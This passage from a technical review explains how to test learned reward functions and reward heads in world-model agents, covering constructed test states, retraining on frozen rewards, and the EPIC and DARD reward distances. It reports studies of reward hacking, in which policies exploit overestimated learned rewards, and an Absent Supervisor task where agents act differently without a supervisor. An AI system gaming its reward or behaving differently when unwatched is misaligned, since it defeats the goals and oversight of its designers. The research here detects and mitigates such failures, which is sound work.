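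On the small Memory Maze, giving the reward head the memory raised its score from 0.154 to 0.587 for out-of-view objects and from 0.482 to 0.679 for visible ones, so the memory helped most where the latent state was least informative. An average over all steps would have hidden this difference because most steps involve no arrival.

The comparison for out-of-view objects includes an arrival only if the memory, updated with the model's own predicted movements, places the object within reach just before the reward. This is a weakness because different models predict slightly different movements, so the test can include different arrivals for each. The test also leaves out cases in which the memory went wrong. The score therefore measures how well a head predicts the reward when the memory is roughly right, but gives little information about how often the memory is roughly right.

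Better anticipation did not always bring better control. The experiments include agents whose memory stayed frozen during imagination, so that a remembered object kept the same direction and distance however the agent moved. All the agents in this table trained with the open-loop loss, and the scores are for out-of-view objects:

| Memory in imagination | Does the head use it? | Score, Memory Maze 9×9 | Return | Score, MiniWorld | Return |
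|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 0.063 | 17.18 | 0.222 | 18.52 |
| Frozen | Yes | 0.146 | 12.08 | 0.290 | 3.37 |
| Updated | No | 0.154 | 19.69 | 0.447 | 20.83 |
| Updated | Yes | 0.587 | 25.20 | 0.787 | 21.83 |

Giving the reward head a frozen memory raised its score in both mazes, but the agent's return fell by 5 in one and collapsed in the other. In MiniWorld, the head scored far higher with the updated memory than without it, but the gain in return was small and uncertain.

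A likely reason is that the test follows recorded actions, while the actor trains on actions it chooses itself. With a frozen memory, an object that was close at the start of a rollout stays close even if the actor walks away from it. The head may then predict rewards for movements that earn none. The recorded episodes come from competent agents and contain few such movements, so a head can do well on these episodes and still reward the actor for the wrong movements. To find these errors, a tester would have to let the actor choose the imagined actions and then execute them in the real maze, as Berger and colleagues did in their simulator.

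## A reward regressor that fits its data by the wrong rule

The maze agents with a frozen memory had reward heads that did well on recorded episodes but probably still rewarded the wrong movements. In a simple enough environment, a tester can work out what rule such a network follows, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They recorded transitions from an expert policy and trained networks to predict each transition's true reward. A reward head learns in the same way, but these networks were not part of an agent, so they show what semantic drift could lead to, but not how a head inside an agent would reach that result.

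### Two rules that agree on the recorded data

The environment was a gridworld, rendered as greyscale images of 11 × 11 pixels. Each episode had one goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right. The network received two images, s from before the step and s′ from after it. The environment's code found the goal in s and gave a reward of 1 if the agent covered it in s′, and 0 otherwise.

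Michaud and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward responded to a small change in each pixel. The response came mainly from s′. A network that ignores s cannot be following the environment's rule, because it needs s to locate the goal. They guessed that the network instead outputs 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′, and 1 if none is. They then built three transitions by hand to test the guess:

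| Constructed transition | True reward | Output under the guessed rule | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The first two outputs match the guess. The third suggests the network subtracts something for each visible goal, instead of only checking whether there is one.

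The expert's data could not have revealed the wrong rule, just as the parcel robot's data could not reveal a head that responded only to the lamp. There is always exactly one goal, which disappears from the image only when the agent covers it, so the right and wrong rules both predict every reward correctly, even in held-out episodes. An exploring policy would not help either if the episode ends at the goal, because no action can add or remove a goal. This error is worse than the underestimate of room B, which a single visit would have revealed.

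More generally, suppose two rules disagree on a share p of the transitions in D, by at most M. Their reward errors over D then differ by at most pM. If p is 0, the errors are identical, however many episodes the tester holds out. If p is small, the test set may contain no transition on which the rules disagree, as with the random episodes in Jiang's corridor. The tester can avoid this problem by constructing a state where the rules disagree.

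In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. Training is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained networks that differed only in choices such as the random seed, for applications from medical imaging to language processing. The networks did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed inputs.

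A tester could train several reward heads with different seeds and compare them on the same constructed states. If they disagree, the data did not determine the rule. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the wrong rule may be easier for every network to learn.

### A good policy from bad predictions

Michaud and colleagues next used the same network in a gridworld with goals in both corners. The network output about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward was 1, and slightly negative values elsewhere. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

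The likely reason is that reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The negative values may also have helped. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent that loses a little on every step loses less by getting there quickly. If the outputs had instead been 0.1 for an ordinary step and 0.2 for reaching a goal, reaching a goal would still have scored higher, but with γ = 0.99 the agent could have collected a return of up to 10 by staying away.

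Michaud and colleagues also imagine an environment where the learned rule would fail. It contains an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. The network would then output 1 because no goal is visible, so the agent would learn to go to the object and earn a true return of 0. If the episode continued, the network would output 1 on every later step, giving a predicted return of about 100 at γ = 0.99.

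A world model could cause a similar failure without any such object. If the goal disappears from an imagined rollout, a head with this rule predicts a reward for an empty grid. Michaud and colleagues did not test this, since their networks were not part of a world model.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues trained similar networks on two Atari games, with a true reward of 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. They blurred each part of the screen in turn and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest.

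The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's predictions stayed accurate, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

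They also trained policies on the true reward and on each network's output, with and without the score on the screen:

| Game | Score shown? | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score made the Seaquest network's predictions worse, yet its policy's return came closer to that of the policy trained on the true reward. The gap narrowed mostly because the policy trained on the true reward lost almost half its return. The Breakout network relied on the ball, as it should, but its policies earned less than 40% of the return available from the true reward. A policy's return is therefore a poor guide to the rule its reward network uses. The table gives no error bars, so small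 differences in it mean little.

Earlier work on learning rewards from people blocked this shortcut. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) replaced the score with a black background. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) also hid the number of lives and, in some games, other indicators such as Seaquest's oxygen meter. A reward head that receives the whole screen can use the same shortcut.

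### When good behaviour hides a wrong rule

A wrong rule is most likely to be harmless when the agent behaves well, has finished training, and is in an environment that will not change. The gridworld policies reached their goals, and many different reward functions share an optimal policy. Michaud and colleagues accept that their methods flag harmless differences along with harmful ones. The risk is greater while a policy is still training on the learned reward, which can draw it to overestimated states such as room C.

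In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on comparisons between trajectories instead of on reward values. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward came to depend on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance.

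This reward ranked 97.6% of test comparisons correctly. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so a policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and behind it. That policy's average true return was −27, compared with 129 for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the learned reward, the worse policy had a return of 277 and the better one had 124.

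A policy's success rate can rise even when its reward model has learned the wrong rule. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Policies trained in simulation showed the same pattern on a physical robot.

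This was hard to see from Robometer's overall accuracy. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. Most failures made little progress, and these were easy to tell from successes.

Both outcomes became more common because their average scores, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, were above the 0.32 average for all attempts. When training changes a policy only slightly, outcomes that score above the average become more frequent. Robometer's training data may explain why wrong-drawer failures scored almost as high as successes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that such models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and synthetic failures. In a successful demonstration,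 the object that moves is usually the one named in the instruction, so a model can fit most of these demonstrations without learning to check whether the two match.

Luo and colleagues corrected the reward by scoring constructed images. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, put every object not named in the instruction back where it started, and scored the new images. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9.

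### Edited inputs for language reward models

Much of the recent work with edited inputs tests reward models that score language models' written answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer or vaguer, or to add jargon, lists or flattery. The models' preferences between the two versions conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases. Further training on edited examples reduced this to 32.5%, but the average score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, barely changed. The average did not reflect the improvement, much as held-out episodes could not distinguish the two gridworld rules.

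A test should also look for bias in both directions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared short and long versions of correct answers to maths problems. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and could prefer a wrong answer to a long correct one. A tester who checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed the bias against them.

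*RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), automates the steps Michaud and colleagues followed by hand. A language model proposes a behaviour that the reward model might favour. The method then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Even the best versions passed only 41–48% of the time, depending on the reward model, so a plausible guess about a network's rule still needs to be tested.

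The timing of the test matters too. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly measured during training how superficial edits changed a reward model's preferences, and gave less weight to the examples most affected. Accuracy on hard benchmark questions rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Measuring only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5%, probably because the model had not yet developed its shortcuts. A tester could therefore include constructed states in the fixed set used to compare a reward head's checkpoints for semantic drift.

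### Unintended changes and unreachable states

An edit can change more than the tester intends. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite film reviews to change whether they began with a vowel. The rewrites also corrected typos, which the reward model penalised. In data where only reviews beginning with a vowel had typos, the first letter therefore seemed to affect the score. Reber and colleagues removed this false effect by rewriting each review a second time and comparing the two rewrites, both with corrected spelling. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check by rendering the final scene again without moving anything. Training on the scores from these re-rendered scenes still increased wrong-drawer failures, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

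A constructed state may also be one the agent can never reach. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore compares whole sequences of actions from the same starting state, so every state in the test is reachable. In the one-goal gridworld, this method would fail to reveal the wrong rule, because no action can remove the goal. Unreachable states are still worth testing if the environment might change or the agent's model might predict them.

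Constructed states are harder to use with a Dreamer-style head, because the latent state it reads also depends on earlier observations. If the tester deletes the goal from one image, the latent state may still contain information about the goal. A better test would be to remove the goal in the simulator and let the agent observe several steps before checking the predicted reward.

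## Learned rewards reused to train a new policy

Constructed states help only if the tester can guess where a learned reward might be wrong. The retraining test instead uses policy training to search for these errors. The tester freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from random initial weights, and measures the new policy's return under the true reward.

The new policy starts out incompetent, so it passes through states that the original policy stopped visiting long ago. It also maximises predicted reward, so it learns to visit states whose reward is overestimated, and those visits do not correct the reward head because it is frozen. In the three-room example, a new policy trained on the first head would keep entering room C, because no new data would lower the prediction of 0.9.

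Retraining is much worse at exposing underestimates than overestimates. Once new data have corrected the learned reward for room C, a new policy enters A and earns 0.6, just as the original policy did. The tester would notice the missed reward in B only by training another policy on the true reward. A thorough test therefore compares the new policy with both the original policy and one trained on the true reward.

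### Finding the cause of a low return

A new policy can also do badly because its training failed. Let π₀ be the original policy and π₁ the new one, with J for true return and Ĵ for the return that the frozen reward predicts. The difference in true return splits in the same way as regret did in the three-room example:

J(π₀) − J(π₁) = [J(π₀) − Ĵ(π₀)] + [Ĵ(π₀) − Ĵ(π₁)] + [Ĵ(π₁) − J(π₁)].

A tester can measure every term by running both policies in the environment and recording the true and predicted rewards. The first bracket is the underestimate of the original policy, the second is the new policy's shortfall in predicted return, and the third is the overestimate of the new policy. Here are two invented cases in which the true return drops from 100 to 40:

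| | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100 | 95 |
| New policy that exploits an error | 40 | 120 |
| New policy whose training failed | 40 | 45 |

When the policy exploits an error in the learned reward, the drop of 60 is 5 − 25 + 80, and overestimated rewards (the 80) account for it. When training fails, the same drop is 5 + 50 + 5. The original policy still scores far higher under the frozen reward (the 50), but the new policy never learned that behaviour.

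The learned reward may still be part of the reason training fails. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that rewards inferred from expert demonstrations often trained much weaker policies than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Many of these rewards also gave a learner little guidance towards good behaviour. Potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best policy, can make that policy much faster or slower to find. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by averaging several reward networks, using a more stable loss and resetting the policy at random during reward learning. The resets presumably help because they keep giving the reward network examples of behaviour from a policy early in training.

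*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) gave ten trained policies per task 500 more updates against a frozen world model. The average true return fell by 22.4 on a running task and 28.5 on a walking task, while the model's predicted return did not rise on average. For comparison, the best policies earned about 116 on the running task and 171 on the walking task. The experiment does not separate reward errors from dynamics errors.

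### Retraining failures in Atari and HalfCheetah

Most retraining studies use rewards learned from comparisons. A person, or a program that knows the true reward, sees two segments of behaviour and picks the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two segments, the model's probability that the first one wins is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and training adjusts the reward network to make the observed choices likely.

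In 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reported a retraining experiment on nine games. In each game, a new agent trained on the frozen reward network from the most successful run. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained alongside the reward network, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, which is consistent with the agents exploiting errors in the learned reward.

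In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from a program's choices followed the true score well on the trained agent's own play, so a test on that play would have missed the problem. During the original runs, the annotator kept comparing new segments, so any exploit that became common soon received bad labels, whereas the frozen reward received no such correction.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about retraining. One of its environments was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated runner gains reward for forward speed and loses a little for effort. The original policy and the reward network learned together over 50 rounds, using 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. A program chose the preferred segment in each comparison based on the true reward, with some randomness.

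McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, so larger totals meant more training between data collections. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for 50 retraining runs. More training raised the original policy's return but lowered the new policies' returns. A tester who looked only at the original policy would therefore have preferred the rewards that were worst for retraining.

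The comparison data probably explain this. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the segments were concentrated at high true rewards, while a 1-million-step dataset covered the range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the high-reward region and guides a randomly initialized policy poorly.

This effect could be strong. Suppose a policy needs 500,000 steps to learn to run well. If training lasts 1 million steps, each of the 50 rounds has 20,000 steps, so 25 rounds collect data while the policy is still learning. If training lasts 8 million steps, each round has 160,000, and only about three rounds fall in the learning period. The number of comparisons collected during that period drops from about 1,000 to about 120.

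This remains a hypothesis, because the study did not test whether retraining would recover if low-reward segments were put back into the concentrated datasets. The effect also did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a corner. More training there first improved both the original and the new policies, then made little difference to either, even though the learned rewards eventually moved further from the true reward, as measured by EPIC distance.

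McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the original policy either finds the best behaviour under the learned reward or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. The retraining method may also matter. In the grid, they calculated the new policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so poor guidance at the start of training could not hurt it.

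Retraining does not always fail in larger environments, either. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reused learned rewards on two simulated walking tasks. On the two-legged task, new policies usually did slightly worse than policies trained alongside the reward, which the paper describes as a sign of overfitting to the training transitions. On the four-legged task, new policies trained on rewards from the paper's own method did better at some amounts of feedback.

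### False rewards in an unvisited room

McKinney and colleagues also used a 20 × 20 grid split into an inside room and an outside room by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies learned to stay there, so the comparison data contained little about the outside room.

With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The networks had produced spuriously high rewards in the outside room, sometimes higher than any reward inside. The original policy stayed inside and rarely encountered them. The new policies came from an exact calculation over the whole grid, which finds false rewards even in places an exploring agent is unlikely to reach.

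An ensemble of five networks removed these failures. Each network trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the learned reward was the average of their normalised outputs. In an experiment with 20 seeds, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble barely changed the performance of the original policies, so their returns did not reflect the improvement.

Averaging works here because the networks make similar predictions where they have data and different errors elsewhere. Suppose the outside room has ten regions where a network's prediction is effectively random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the inside room has a predicted reward of 1.5. A single network has a 50% chance of predicting a higher reward for at least one outside region than for the inside room. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which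 reduces that chance to about 0.4%.

The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If all five networks learn the same wrong rule, as they might in the one-goal gridworld, the average follows that rule too. An ensemble also doesn't correct an underestimate that all its members share. The two-room result is good evidence that averaging can suppress random false rewards, but it comes from one small grid.

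### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more encouraging retraining results. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its episodes with those of a fixed reference policy. Simulated choices based on the true reward then show where the current reward is wrong. The training loss favours lowering the reward of bad behaviour over raising the reward of good behaviour.

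Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards in three simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, setting pandemic lockdown rules, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. With three random seeds, the new policies came close to the best achievable return in every task.

Training then continued past the number of steps used during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators. In the glucose simulator, where the original reward had put treatment costs ahead of the patient's health, performance eventually got worse. The study plots only the true return for these runs, so it does not show whether the policy had found an overestimated reward or training had become unstable.

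Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for someone who has to use the reward, but it doesn't correct any errors in the reward. A tester should train for much longer, because the glucose reward would have passed a retraining test that stopped at the usual number of steps.

Two features of PBRR may explain why its rewards worked better for retraining than those in HalfCheetah. The reference policy keeps a second kind of behaviour in the data throughout learning, and the hand-written part of the reward gives some guidance even in states without data. However, the study reports retraining only for PBRR's rewards, so it cannot separate the effects of these features from those of differences between the environments.

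A tester can sometimes predict an exploit from the initial policy's behaviour, without a long retraining run. Luo and colleagues, who found the wrong-drawer failures, also had a robot stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They used the reward model's scores for the initial policy's attempts to predict that training would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Stacks of the decoy then rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. These policies started with some skill, so the method may not predict exploits that only an unskilled policy would find.

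### What carries over to a reward head

The rewards in the Atari, HalfCheetah and two-room experiments were fitted to preferences, and PBRR used preferences to repair its rewards. A reward head instead learns by regression on the environment's reward.

Learning a reward from comparisons leaves more of it undetermined than training a reward head does. Each choice depends only on the difference between two segments' total rewards, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing when the segments have equal length. A network can also put a reward on the wrong step of a segment without changing the segment's total. A reward head has a separate target for every step, which removes both ambiguities on the transitions it trains on.

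Regression doesn't ensure that a learned reward is accurate on transitions outside its training data, so the coverage of that data still matters. The gridworld network that Michaud and colleagues trained by regression matched the true reward on its training transitions but gave very different values on others.

The closest evidence for a reward head is in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). In one experiment, they trained a reward network to predict observed rewards, froze it, and continued to train the policy on its predictions. The environments contained faulty bonuses that the initial data almost always excluded, so the network was supposed to learn the intended reward without them. In five of seven tasks, the policies matched those trained on the intended reward.

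In the three robot tasks among those five, the reward networks learned only from random behaviour, yet they could be used to train competent policies, including in a version of HalfCheetah. Random behaviour covers the states where a new policy begins, which fits the explanation that McKinney and colleagues give for the failures they report. But HalfCheetah's reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs, so a network may extrapolate from slow to fast running more easily than it could with a complicated reward.

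One of the two failures occurred in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld where the agent should avoid a certain cell whether or not a supervisor is present. It failed because the reward network had trained only with the supervisor present. When the supervisor was absent half the time, nine of ten policies did worse than the worst policy trained on the intended reward.

Averaging across runs can hide a similar failure. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the policy in one of ten runs exploited errors in the frozen network. Its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed, but the ten-run average barely changed. A tester should therefore report each retraining run separately. Opryshko and colleagues started from pretrained policies, so their experiment is not a full retraining test. A policy trained from scratch might encounter other errors.

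It is less clear whether longer training of the original policy would damage a reward head. In HalfCheetah, the number of comparisons was fixed, so longer training left fewer labels from the period when the policy was still learning. A reward head receives a label at every step, so its early data become a smaller share of the total but remain available unless the replay buffer deletes them. Any damage may therefore depend on buffer size. A direct test would train the same agent with a small buffer and with one that keeps everything, then train new policies on each reward head.

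The ensemble result also needs testing, because several reward heads in one agent would normally read the same latent state. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar state as a familiar one, every head receives the same misleading input and averaging their outputs cannot help. Separate encoders would make the errors more independent but would require much more compute.

Some agents already train policies on frozen reward heads. Dreamer 4 does so by default, and *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) fits a head to offline data and freezes it before policy training. Both start from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour and keep a frozen copy of it as a reference. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues penalise the new policy for moving away from that copy. Retraining from random weights would therefore be a harsher test of the head than these agents' normal use. Starting from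 the imitating policy and keeping the penalty gives a better estimate of the harm to expect, while starting from random weights tests more of the head for errors.

If the new policy trains inside the learned model, a low true return may come from wrong dynamics rather than wrong rewards. To focus on the reward, the tester can train the policy in the real environment, pass its observations through the frozen encoder, and use the head's predictions as the training reward, recording the true rewards only for scoring.

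## EPIC and DARD, two reward distances that sample different transitions

Retraining a policy on the learned reward takes a long time, and the policy's return can be low because training failed, even if the reward is correct. A reward distance compares the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Average reward error does too, but it counts differences that cannot change what an agent should do.

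### A large error that does no harm

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and leaves the building through a left or a right corridor. Leaving from the left corridor gives a reward of 1, and leaving from the right one gives 0.5. Entering a corridor gives nothing, and γ is 0.9. A learned reward equals the true one plus the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Φ, called the potential, can be any function of state. Here it is 10 in the left corridor, −10 in the right one, and 0 in the hall and outside.

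| Step | True reward | Learned reward | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to left corridor | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Left corridor to outside | 1 | −9 | −10 |
| Hall to right corridor | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Right corridor to outside | 0.5 | 10.5 | +10 |

The best policy goes left. The reward error averages 9.5 on its two steps, although no true reward exceeds 1. But the learned return for going left is 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, which equals the true return. The learned return for going right is −9 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 0.45, which is also correct. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore goes left and has no regret.

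Adding such a term is called potential shaping. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change, and the discounted potential of the last state. In endless episodes, discounting shrinks this second potential to zero. In episodes that end, every terminal state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If the right corridor had its own exit with a potential of 2, the learned return for going right would rise by 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to 2.07, and the robot would choose the wrong side.

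Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also changes the predictions but not the best policy. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a tiny error can reverse every preference. If two rooms have true rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, a head that swaps them is off by only 0.02 on each but always ranks the worse room higher.

Shaping is harmless only if the agent adds up predicted rewards to the end of the episode. But MuZero's search adds a few predicted rewards to a value the agent learned from real rewards. If the two corridors' potentials were swapped, a one-step search would score going left at −9 + 0.9 × 1 = −8.1 and going right at 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 9.45, so it would go right.

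### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues designed the reward distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to be unaffected by shaping and rescaling. The tester chooses a coverage distribution D over transitions and separate distributions over states and actions, usually all from the same data.

EPIC first converts each reward function R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

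S and S′ are states drawn independently, and A is a random action. If R contains shaping, its value on a transition out of s includes −Φ(s). The average reward for moving from s to a random state also includes −Φ(s), so subtracting that average removes it. The average for moving out of s′ similarly removes γΦ(s′). The last term cancels what remains, including any constant added to every reward. A reward and its shaped version therefore have the same canonical form.

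The tester then samples transitions from D, computes both canonical rewards on each one, and finds their Pearson correlation ρ. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change the distance, because it does not change the correlation.

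A simpler method is to correlate the total rewards of whole episodes, but this fails if episodes start in states with different potentials. On a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards with this method and less than 0.001 with EPIC. They made 25 comparisons on this task in 17 seconds with a quick version of EPIC, and estimated that training policies for the same purpose would take over four hours.

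### The regret bound and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as D contains it. It does the same job as the density ratio in the three-room example.

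For a robot with four actions in a 10 × 10 grid, a uniform D over every combination of state, action and next state allows K to be as large as 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. If each action from a given cell always leads to the same next cell, only 400 of these transitions can happen, and a uniform D over those keeps K to 400 or less. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering plausible transitions broadly, which keeps K finite, and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones, which keeps it small. The bound is still loose, because with γ = 0.99 it allows regret of up to 1,600 times the distance even if K and ‖R‖₂ are both 1.

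The bound holds for any dynamics, as long as D covers the transitions the two policies produce under those dynamics. This is EPIC's main advantage over retraining. In a 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, so retraining there could wrongly suggest that they are equivalent. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27. If the agent can slip, only one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour to avoid a costly fall.

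### Random, expert and mixed coverage in PointMaze

In PointMaze, the agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using data from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% chance at each step. They also trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

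| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixed data | Return of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

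The four learned rewards rank the same in every column, and each one's distance changes by less than a factor of two. The high distances also predicted a retraining failure. The policies trained alongside the two demonstration-based rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained on the same rewards did far worse. When the wall was in a different place, new policies trained on the regression and preference rewards still did well, and those trained on the other two still did badly.

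Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely gets there, so on random data Mirage has a smaller distance from the true reward than any learned reward does. On expert data its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Only the mixture of random and expert actions reveals the difference, because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones take it off the direct path.

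Very narrow coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a small square without the goal, the distance for the regression reward rose to 0.705, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward.

### The objection to impossible transitions

Leaving impossible transitions out of D removes them from the correlation but not from the canonical form, which pairs states at random. To compute the canonical reward for the robot's step from the hall to the left corridor, for example, EPIC uses a reward for jumping from the left corridor straight into the right one. Skalse and colleagues add that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold if the canonical form and the correlation use different distributions.

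Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward's output on such transitions is arbitrary. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain nothing like it, so the network may output any number, and the averages carry this error into the canonical rewards of ordinary transitions.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics:

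C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards. Shaping cancels even if the transition model is wrong.

DARD can still need rewards for some impossible transitions, because in the last term S″ follows s′ instead of S′. Suppose a robot moves at most one cell per step along a corridor of 100 cells. For a step from cell 50 to cell 51, S′ is between 49 and 51 and S″ is between 50 and 52, so DARD may need the reward for a jump of three cells, from 49 to 52. EPIC may need the reward for a jump of 99 cells.

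Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These results use data from random policies:

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible transitions, noise on others | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
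| Regression on shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression on ordinary data | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
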